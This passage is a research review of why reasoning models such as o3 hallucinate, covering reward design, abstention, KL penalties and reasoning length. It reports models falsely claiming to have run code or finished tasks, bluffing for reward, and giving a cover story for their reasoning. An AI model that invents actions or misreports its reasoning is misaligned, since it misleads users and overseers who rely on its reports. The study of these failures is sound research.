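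The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of complete training pipelines as an open debate, with Yao, Liu and colleagues on one side and Li and Ng on the other. Comparing finished models can't settle it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* calls such comparisons "pipeline-confounded" because data, rewards and optimization all change together. Yao, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit and ask for experiments with stricter controls.

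### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng also argue mathematically that an outcome-only reward leads to hallucination. They consider a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and their objective has no KL term.

The first theorem concerns noise. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let $v$ be the change in the weights that a right answer would call for. A single sampled answer gives an update of $v$ with probability $p$ and of zero otherwise. The average update is $pv$, and its variance is

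$$
p\|v\|^2-p^2\|v\|^2=p(1-p)\|v\|^2
$$

Li and Ng conclude that the variance is extremely high when right answers are rare, but the formula $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer, gives a low variance in that case. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. The noise does grow relative to the signal, because the standard deviation equals the average update when $p$ is 0.5 and is about ten times as large when $p$ is 0.01. Training on hard questions is therefore erratic, but erratic updates needn't favour false statements. The calculation also assumes one answer at a time, whereas GRPO compares a group of them.

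The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep its entropy above some minimum to go on discovering right answers, and that this spread raises the risk of hallucination. But the training objective doesn't enforce this minimum, and entropy often falls during training, as DAPO's developers found. Hu and colleagues cite other research in which basic reinforcement-learning algorithms easily made entropy collapse. High entropy also doesn't always mean hallucination, because some of the probability could go to "I don't know".

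The third theorem states that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it always gives the same false birth year, every attempt scores zero, so the gradient is zero and the reward never changes the answer. This is correct, and in GRPO it happens when every answer in a group is wrong. But it only explains why reinforcement learning may fail to remove a false belief, not why it would create one. A model that always says "I don't know" gets stuck in the same way.

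Near such a point, a KL penalty would still pull the model back towards the reference model's mixture of answers, which helps only if the reference model gave the wrong answer a lower probability. The theorems don't cover this effect, and none implies that a model trained with a penalty would hallucinate less than one trained without it.

### Rewarding each step for being factual

Li and Ng's remedy changes the reward and keeps a small penalty. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), adds a check on the reasoning to GRPO:

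1. The model answers a question that comes with relevant passages from Wikipedia.
2. A program splits the reasoning into sentences, and a checking model called HHEM-2.1 compares each one with the passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither.
3. The answer's reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer, plus the average of the sentence scores.
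4. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual. FSPO then reverses the sign for any sentence whose factual score disagrees with it.

If a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 but its reasoning contains a sentence that the passages contradict, ordinary GRPO would make that sentence more likely, as in Atmakuru and Goyal's example of Mount Everest in Arizona. FSPO gives the sentence's tokens an advantage of −1.73, so training makes the sentence less likely and still reinforces the rest. In a bad answer, FSPO makes a supported sentence more likely and still discourages the rest.

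The reward also makes abstaining more favorable, because "I don't know" would presumably count as neutral and receive 0, while a wrong answer with mostly contradicted reasoning receives less than 0. Oddly, a wrong answer whose every sentence is supported receives 1, the same as a right answer whose reasoning is entirely neutral.

The researchers trained three models for one pass through about 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems, with plain GRPO on the maths and a KL coefficient of 0.001 throughout. They report these scores before and after training:

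| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2%, 58.4% | 48.0%, 83.0% | 39.5%, 52.0% | 35.7%, 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7%, 54.0% | 38.4%, 64.7% | 32.0%, 50.0% | 51.6%, 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4%, 41.1% | 36.7%, 67.1% | 12.2%, 42.0% | 33.1%, 68.3% |

Every score rose with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the same value DeepSeek used for R1. Truthfulness can evidently improve a lot or decline at this coefficient, so the rest of the training must matter a great deal.

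Some of the improvement on HaluEval-QA probably comes from learning the answer format, since two of the three models began well below chance. HaluEval-QA's questions also come from HotpotQA, one of FSPO's two sources of factual training questions, so the test resembles the training. The gains on TruthfulQA and HalluQA are harder to explain this way.

FSPO did better than plain GRPO trained on the same data on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, and its reasoning contained more supported statements at a similar length. Li and Ng show this only as curves for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and leave plain GRPO out of their results table. They also found that increasing the number of factual training questions from 1,000 to 2,000 improved HaluEval-QA results, but 4,000 and 8,000 gave mediocre results, and mathematics performance fell at 8,000.

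## Does rewarding only correct answers teach models to guess?

The usual outcome-only reward gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention, whereas FSPO can score the wrong answer lower. If a model is asked for a birth year, the outcome-only reward gives 0 for a wrong year or "I don't know" and 1 for the right year, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. This incentive to guess exists with or without a KL penalty, and it is the leading alternative to dropping the penalty as an explanation for o3's false answers.

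### The break-even confidence

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect an average score of $p-\lambda(1-p)$ if it answers. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$
p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}
$$

Researchers call this threshold Chow's rule, after a result from 1970. The table applies it to the obscure chemists whose birth years the model guesses correctly 20% of the time:

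| Cost of a wrong answer ($\lambda$) | Break-even confidence | Average score for guessing at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |

Whether a reward encourages guessing depends on the gap between its scores for a wrong answer and an abstention. *DAPO* gives −1 to every response that isn't the right answer, which would include "I don't know", so guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining at any confidence above zero.

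GRPO turns this incentive into updates. Suppose the policy answers a question about one chemist eight times, guessing four times and abstaining four times, and one guess is right. The right guess has an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven responses each have −0.38. The four guesses average 0.38, so the update favours guessing over abstaining. Under this reward, an abstention can never have a positive advantage.

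However, an update can discourage only the abstentions that the policy produces, and the policy may produce very few on maths problems with known answers. Maths training would make a model guess when asked about people only if a general habit of answering carried over to those questions.

### Why benchmarks favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes the incentive to guess in a general theory of hallucination. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

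The first half of the theory concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which pretraining tends to produce. It doesn't apply to a model that always says "I don't know". Some of a reasoning model's false answers may therefore come from its base model.

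The second half of the paper explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but its scale may still rank an abstention below an answer containing a hallucination. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

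They propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is Chow's rule in reverse, since a target of 75% requires a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The proof shows what a perfect test-taker would do, but Kalai and colleagues report no training experiment showing that real models learn to do it. Benchmarks can only affect a model indirectly, through the rewards, data and checkpoints that developers choose. The link is more direct for reasoning models because their training reward is often itself a right-or-wrong grade.

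Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, before its reasoning models, so this loss of calibration isn't unique to reasoning models.

### Two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA

The company's accompanying post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates the argument with the SimpleQA scores of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, which have similar accuracy but very different hallucination rates. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures, as shares of all questions, and the last follows from them:

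| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate among attempts | 54% | 76% |

On a leaderboard that counts only accuracy, o4-mini would rank above gpt-5-thinking-mini. It guessed on 51 more questions per hundred, and if the two models did equally well on the questions both attempted, about 4% of those extra guesses were right. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

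The comparison doesn't show that an accuracy-based reward made o4-mini guess, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it rewarded either model or what else it changed between them.

### Training on maths and losing refusals

The most direct evidence about training itself comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025). They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO for 200 steps on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

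They then tested the models on questions that have no answer:

- UMWP contains maths word problems that people labelled as unanswerable.
- SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located.
- SUM, their own test, contains 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered to make them unanswerable. One example in o3-mini's instructions removes the length of a charity race and still asks how much money the runner's parents will donate.

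Refusals fell in all four models. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. The models' average refusal rates were already low before training, between zero and about 20%.

This happened even though Shi and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with a coefficient listed as 0.001 in their training settings. A model can therefore stop abstaining without the penalty being dropped. They didn't try a coefficient of zero or a stronger one, so we can't tell from the study how much worse the loss of abstention would have been without the penalty, or whether a coefficient of 0.04 would have prevented it. In the chemist example, a coefficient of 0.001 cancelled only 1.5% of the reward's push towards answering, so the result is about what the theory predicts.

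Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only a refusal earned 1. They left the KL coefficient and the other settings unchanged. Each cell below gives the refusal rate after ordinary training, then after training with the mixture:

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% |
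| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% |

Three of the models went from almost never refusing to usually refusing. The smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems, perhaps because it refused so rarely at first that training had few refusals to reward. Scores on ordinary maths mostly fell little or not at all. Qwen2.5-7B's score did not drop on MATH-500 and fell 2 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but it fell 8 points on a small set of competition problems.

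A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would generally have earned more by answering than by refusing. With one problem in ten unanswerable, refusing everything would earn 0.1 on average. Answering everything would earn 0.9 times the model's accuracy on the answerable problems, which exceeds 0.1 when that accuracy is above 11%. The larger models must therefore have learned to recognise at least some unanswerable maths problems.

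The results on factual questions are less convincing. Shi and colleagues used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware and didn't test the models on factual questions that have answers. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than maths would get a perfect refusal score, so the 99% score may partly reflect that habit. The scoring also counted a response as a refusal only if it used the exact phrase "I don't know." in the required format. A model that wrote "the problem can't be solved" would have counted as hallucinating, so part of the fall in refusals after ordinary training could be a change in wording.

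### When a penalty for errors tips a model into silence

If the reward causes guessing, penalizing wrong answers should make the model abstain again. Ideally, the model would decline questions where its chance of being right is below the break-even confidence and answer the rest. In practice, small models don't do this very well.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested several penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using GRPO on GSM8K. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems that it answered. If it treated every problem alike, answering and abstaining would pay equally when $\lambda=p/(1-p)$, or 2.34. They trained on both sides of this value for 100 steps:

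| Cost of a wrong answer ($\lambda$) | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention rate on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The original model abstained on 2% of the problems. With the two lower penalties, the trained models still answered most of the problems that they should have declined under Chow's rule. With the highest penalty, they declined even the problems that the original model had solved eight times out of eight. Their decisions to answer or decline seem to have depended more on the average reward across all problems than on their chances of solving each one.

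Training improved the model's maths, which explains the apparent exception at a penalty of 2.93. The model started with 70% accuracy, below the 75% needed for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining, but its accuracy when it answered passed 75% within 40 steps. It did show some judgement, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had found hard and 1% of the others. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only about 80%, short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering.

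### Why small changes in payoff can decide a run

Bottman and Oblomkov treat abstention as one case of a more general choice. One response earns a sure payoff $b$, while the other earns $r$ if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$. The risky response should win if

$$
\frac{pr}{b}>1
$$

Adding the same amount $\lambda$ to every score doesn't change GRPO's advantages. After this shift, abstaining always earns $\lambda$ and a right answer earns $1+\lambda$, which gives Chow's rule again. With an ordinary outcome-only reward, $\lambda$ is zero, so abstaining earns nothing and answering is always the better choice.

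In the main experiments, a model can earn a guaranteed reward by bluffing. Suppose it must judge whether a program is correct. No set of tests can fully confirm that it is, so the model may be rewarded for answering "correct" even when the program has a bug that the tests missed. The model is rewarded for answering "buggy" only if it supplies an input on which the program fails.

They studied this mostly with logic puzzles, which ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earned 0.6 for claiming that it does, with no valid proof. It earned $r$ for claiming that it doesn't, provided that it listed everything that does follow. Their 3-billion-parameter model could produce a valid list 77% of the time. The last column gives the share of unprovable statements that the model correctly called unprovable at the end of training:

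| Payoff for a valid list ($r$) | $pr/b$ | Honest answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.80 | 0% in all three runs |
| 0.722 | 0.93 | 35% and 76% |
| 0.737 | 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs |
| 0.831 | 1.07 | 94% and 96% |

The runs at 0.95 lasted 160 steps, and the others lasted 100. Raising the payoff from 0.621 to 0.737 was enough to change the outcome from complete collapse to a mostly honest model.

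Bottman and Oblomkov explain this by two competing effects. When $pr/b$ is slightly below 1, bluffing earns more reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer. Meanwhile, the model gets better at writing valid lists because only valid lists are rewarded. In the runs at 0.95, the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted $pr/b$ above 1. If this happens while the model still makes honest attempts, they become more common again. If they have already died out, the model has none left to improve. Close to the threshold, the outcome can depend on which answers the policy happens to sample. The two runs at 0.93 looked the same for the first 30 steps.

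The explanation was tested with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving the lists could not raise it. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed.

All of these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The final share of honest answers still ranged from 0% to almost 100% depending on the payoff, so this small penalty didn't keep the model's honesty near its starting level. Like Shi and colleagues' study, these experiments can't show what a stronger penalty would have done.

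The collapsed models still encoded the difference between the puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. In ten collapsed models, it still ranked a provable statement above an unprovable one 92% to 99% of the time. A reward can therefore produce false answers without destroying the information needed to avoid them. This was a logic task, though, and nobody has shown the same for facts about people in o3.

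Rewarding one verdict too heavily also causes errors. Setting $pr/b$ to 3 led two code models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. Too large a reward for "I don't know" could likewise make a model decline questions it can answer.

### The KL penalty at the extremes

One might expect a KL penalty to stop a model from ending up at 0% or 100% attempts. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it may not. Let $a$ be the attempt rate, $v$ its log-odds and $v_0$ the log-odds in the reference model. The force with which the penalty pulls $v$ back is

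$$
\beta\,a(1-a)(v-v_0)
$$

The reward's push on $v$ contains the same factor, $a(1-a)$, which shrinks towards zero when the model answers almost nothing. Both forces therefore weaken, and the model stays in that state for a very long time. Their theory covers rewards under which answering every question loses points on average, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs with the highest penalty.

The factor shrinks in the same way when a model answers almost every question. If the reference model answers half the questions, the KL penalty's pull back towards abstaining is about 29 times weaker when the policy answers 99.9% of them than when it answers 90%. The penalty may slow the loss of abstention, but it will restore abstention only slowly once the policy has almost stopped abstaining.

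Che and colleagues also found that GRPO's normalisation can change how accurate a model must be before it learns to answer rather than abstain. Suppose a group has one attempt and seven abstentions. The attempt has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. When attempts are this rare, the policy learns to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, even if the designers intended a threshold of 75%. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division, so their results don't have this problem.

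The proofs make strong assumptions about how the model decides whether to answer, and Che and colleagues say that their main theorem does not cover an ordinary language model. Their experiments are more persuasive. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A larger model, in a single run, eventually began to answer again.

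### How well the explanation fits o3

If rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess, o3 should attempt more questions than o1. It attempted 92% of PersonQA questions, compared with 63% for o1. Accuracy over all questions should also rise, or at least not fall, since some guesses will be right. o3 answered 59% of all questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1.

The guessing explanation doesn't by itself predict that o3 would be wrong more often when it answers. But if o1 declined the hardest questions and o3 attempted them, those attempts could account for the whole rise in the error rate on attempted questions. We can't tell from OpenAI's totals whether o3 also lost some knowledge.

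A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI also trained o1 and o3-mini with reinforcement learning, yet both attempted fewer PersonQA questions than the chat model GPT-4o. If reinforcement learning on checkable answers always taught guessing, these models should have guessed more. Perhaps o3 had enough extra training to learn to guess. OpenAI may also have rewarded the earlier models for declining to answer, or trained them on more unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a small difference in the training data could be enough to change how often a model guesses.

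The incentive to guess also can't explain all the accuracy losses in open models. Replacing an abstention with a guess can add right answers but can't take any away. Yet DAPO-Qwen-32B scored almost 6 points lower than its base model on TriviaQA, and all four Olmo 3 models lost accuracy on PopQA during reinforcement learning. Something else must have lowered those scores, perhaps weaker recall, faulty reasoning or a change in how the models wrote their answers.

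## Does longer reasoning itself add false claims?

A reasoning model writes far more text before it answers than a chat model does, and any sentence in that text can be false. Reasoning could therefore add false answers regardless of the KL coefficient used in training. A long chain of thought might lead the model to a wrong answer, or training that rewards successful reasoning might change how readily the model answers. The first effect is easier to test because researchers can make a trained model reason for longer or shorter without changing its weights, which keeps its distance from the reference model fixed.

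### Actions that o3 invented

The research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Human testers and AI agents talked with the model, and Transluce used analysis software to search the transcripts for false claims. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some and defended the claim when challenged. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have used its own laptop. In one of these, it said it had copied the numbers in its answer from a 2021 MacBook Pro.

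The testers were looking for such claims, so the figure of 71 does not measure how often ordinary users would see them. Transluce also found that o1 and o3-mini misstated what they could do, and that the o-series models falsely claimed to have run code more often than OpenAI's chat models.

Inventing an action is a different fault from getting a birth year wrong, because a model doesn't need to recall any fact about the world to avoid claiming that it owns a laptop. The two faults also don't seem to be correlated, since o3-mini invented actions too but had the lowest PersonQA hallucination rate in OpenAI's system cards.

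Transluce suggested several causes. Four of them could affect chat models too:

- **Imitation.** Pretraining teaches a model to write as people do, and people really do run code on laptops.
- **Unchecked claims.** Human raters may reward a convincing account of work that they can't verify.
- **Agreement.** A user who asks how the model ran its code has already assumed that it did, and the model may go along with this.
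- **Missing tools.** A model trained with tools may act as though it still has them when they are absent.

The other two possible causes concern how OpenAI builds reasoning models. One is the outcome-only reward, which gives a model nothing for admitting that it can't solve a problem. Pretending to run code might even help it reach right answers. The other is that the model can't see its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asks how it got an answer, it has to reconstruct the method and may invent one.

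Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it couldn't do, with signs of intentional deception in its chain of thought. They argue that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's training on written safety rules, could be another cause of such false claims, and they propose experiments to separate its effect from those of other causes.

### Tests with missing tools

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain o3 to check these ideas, but Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *The Reasoning Trap*. They wrote requests that each required a specific tool from a set of 296, then withheld that tool. In one version of the test, the model had no tools. In the other, it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. The correct response was always to admit that the request was impossible.

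They trained the model with GRPO to use tools, either with a chain of thought before each action or without one:

| Training | Hallucination rate, no tools | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

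The two training runs used the same data, reward and hyperparameters, so a difference in the KL coefficient can't explain the gap between them. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is mainly responsible. But the reward also rose much more for the model that reasoned, by 0.23 compared with 0.06. Comparing the runs at equal reward would show whether reasoning is harmful in itself or only lets the model learn more from a training task in which calling a tool is always the better choice.

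Training a model with tools and then removing them causes some of the invented tool use, as Transluce suspected. It can't be the whole cause, because Yin and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K maths problems, which involve no tools, and its rate of invented tool use still rose steadily. This fits the idea that rewarding only the outcome teaches a model a general habit of producing an answer.

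Turning on reasoning in a finished model has a smaller effect. With an irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B hallucinated on 36.2% of requests without reasoning and 56.8% with it. The rate also rose for Qwen3-8B with no tools and for Qwen3-32B in both versions of the test, but by no more than 4.1 points. With 296 requests, increases that small could be chance.

No study has directly tested the idea about hidden reasoning. The nearest evidence is in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which describes inserting a hint into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and then asking the model to explain its answer. In one example, the model's new reasoning included the real motive, a note that it couldn't be revealed, and a respectable cover story to give instead. A model can therefore give a false account of its reasoning even when it seems to have access to the true one. The paper presents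 this as a case study of two conversations, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is or whether hiding the reasoning makes it worse.

### Making one model reason for longer

There is much better evidence for factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models, including o3-mini and o4-mini but not o3. The researchers adjusted the reasoning effort or token budget in models with such a setting. For the others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. None of the models had web access, and most had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure.

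Longer reasoning rarely made the models more accurate. o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of three tests. The share of all questions that models answered with a hallucination often rose. On 800 SimpleQA questions, it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

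If accuracy stays level while false answers rise by 12 points, abstentions must have fallen by about 12 points. The models had mostly become more willing to answer, and the extra answers were nearly all wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked this question by question and found that 95% of the new false answers gpt-oss-20b gave on SimpleQA at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. The fall in abstentions is stronger evidence than the 95% figure, because the model answers so few SimpleQA questions correctly that it had few correct answers that could become false.

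In some other models, hallucination rates on SimpleQA fell with more reasoning, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mainly because the models became less willing to answer. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it abstained instead. o4-mini's hallucination rate showed no consistent trend. Longer reasoning therefore changes how often many models answer, but not always in the same direction.

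Zhao and colleagues also read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b and found what looked like confirmation bias. In one case the model first wrote that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then added supporting details that it could not check, and became fairly confident in the wrong year. Similarly, research cited by Hu and colleagues found that when models reflected on their own answers, they mostly confirmed what they had already written.

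Their measurement of where wrong answers first appear is less convincing. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, which they describe as earlier. But the reasoning at high effort was over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens.

More computation doesn't necessarily produce more false answers. When Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini answer each question 15 times and took the most common response, its hallucination rate fell by about 5 points, mostly because it abstained more often. The rise in false answers with longer reasoning seems to come from extending a single line of thought, where later steps can build on earlier mistakes, whereas separate attempts can produce different answers.

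### Some reasoning compared with none

Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with reasoning switched off, or set to a minimum, and with a modest amount of it. The attempt rates and error rates below follow from their SimpleQA results:

| Model | Accuracy, off and on | Hallucination rate (of all questions), off and on | Attempt rate, off and on | Error rate among attempts, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
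| GPT-5 | 20.1%, 41.4% | 24.5%, 14.9% | 45%, 56% | 55%, 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0%, 22.1% | 82.4%, 40.6% | 97%, 63% | 85%, 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6%, 22.4% | 29.1%, 48.1% | 42%, 71% | 70%, 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0%, 25.9% | 37.5%, 46.3% | 61%, 72% | 62%, 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8%, 3.3% | 77.1%, 30.0% | 81%, 33% | 95%, 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0%, 3.4% | 48.6%, 33.1% | 53%, 37% | 92%, 91% |

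A little reasoning lowered the hallucination rate in four of the six models. GPT-5 improved the most, answering more questions and making far fewer errors on those it answered. The change in Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles the change from o1 to o3, with more right answers, more false ones and many more attempts, but Gemini's error rate among attempts barely changed.

For GPT-5, the first few hundred tokens of reasoning doubled accuracy and cut false answers by 10 points. Raising reasoning effort from low to high then increased false answers by about 9 points, with little further improvement in accuracy.

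The researchers explain the levelling-off with information theory. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the trained model holds $I$ nats of information about which is right. However long it reasons, the probability that its response is not the right answer is at least

$$
1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}
$$

For a birthday the model never saw, $I$ is zero and $m$ is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. Abstentions count as failures, so the bound doesn't determine how many failures are false answers. It also doesn't rule out that reasoning helps when the model has learned a fact but can't easily retrieve it.

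A search tool removes the limit by supplying new information. When GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by over 10 percentage points. Testing o3 without browsing therefore puts it in the situation where long reasoning is least useful.

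Longer reasoning may matter less when the model is given the facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) measured hallucination in a simulated grid world, which does not test recall from memory. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every reasoning setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum.

### How reasoning can help a model remember

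It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model remember a birth year. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked each question up to 100 times and counted how often at least one answer was right. Reasoning raised this figure in all three models, so it brought out facts that the models almost never produced without it.

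They found two reasons for this. One is the extra computation itself. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on *SimpleQA Verified* still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Real reasoning reached 27.9%, so on a single attempt meaningless filler gave about three quarters of the benefit. Results declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

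The other reason is that related facts help the model retrieve the one it needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but could after listing the other kings. The researchers also switched reasoning off and gave the model only the facts from its earlier reasoning, leaving out statements that gave away the answer. The model kept much of the improvement.

This method of recall depends on the intermediate facts being true. On *SimpleQA Verified*, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question and found a smaller gap. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since reasoning that mentions more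 facts has more chances to include a false one.

Reasoning can also lead a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that thinking repeatedly overturned correct answers on factual tests, but did so much less often on the maths test GSM8K. In maths, each step can build on the conditions given in the problem, whereas a model that only partly remembers someone's biography has little to check its answer against. These reversals can't come from greater willingness to answer, because the model had already answered correctly without thinking. They could help explain why open models lost accuracy. Mistakes in the reasoning could also help explain it, since Li and Ng found that most of the R1 errors they read began with one.

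### Training a model to reason towards facts

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that rewarding reasoning on factual questions improved recall, which is evidence that long reasoning doesn't inevitably produce false claims. They trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with a method similar to GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.01. An exact answer earned 1, a response that contained the right answer along with other text earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0, with a small deduction for bad formatting. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning on the original model's successful reasoning.

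The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, after another model had picked out a single answer from each response:

| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The model improved on questions from datasets it hadn't been trained on, though the SimpleQA gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Its reasoning became only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens on TriviaQA, up from 94, and Ma and Hewitt saw no clear improvement in its quality. Often the trained model reached the right answer sooner. When asked who Canada's first woman prime minister was, the original model answered that there had never been one, while the trained model named Kim Campbell.

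They don't report false answers or abstentions, which matters because their reward encourages guessing. Some of the new right answers could be lucky guesses at questions the model used to decline, and such guessing could have added even more wrong answers. In the Kim Campbell example, a false answer becomes a right one, but it is one of three examples they selected.

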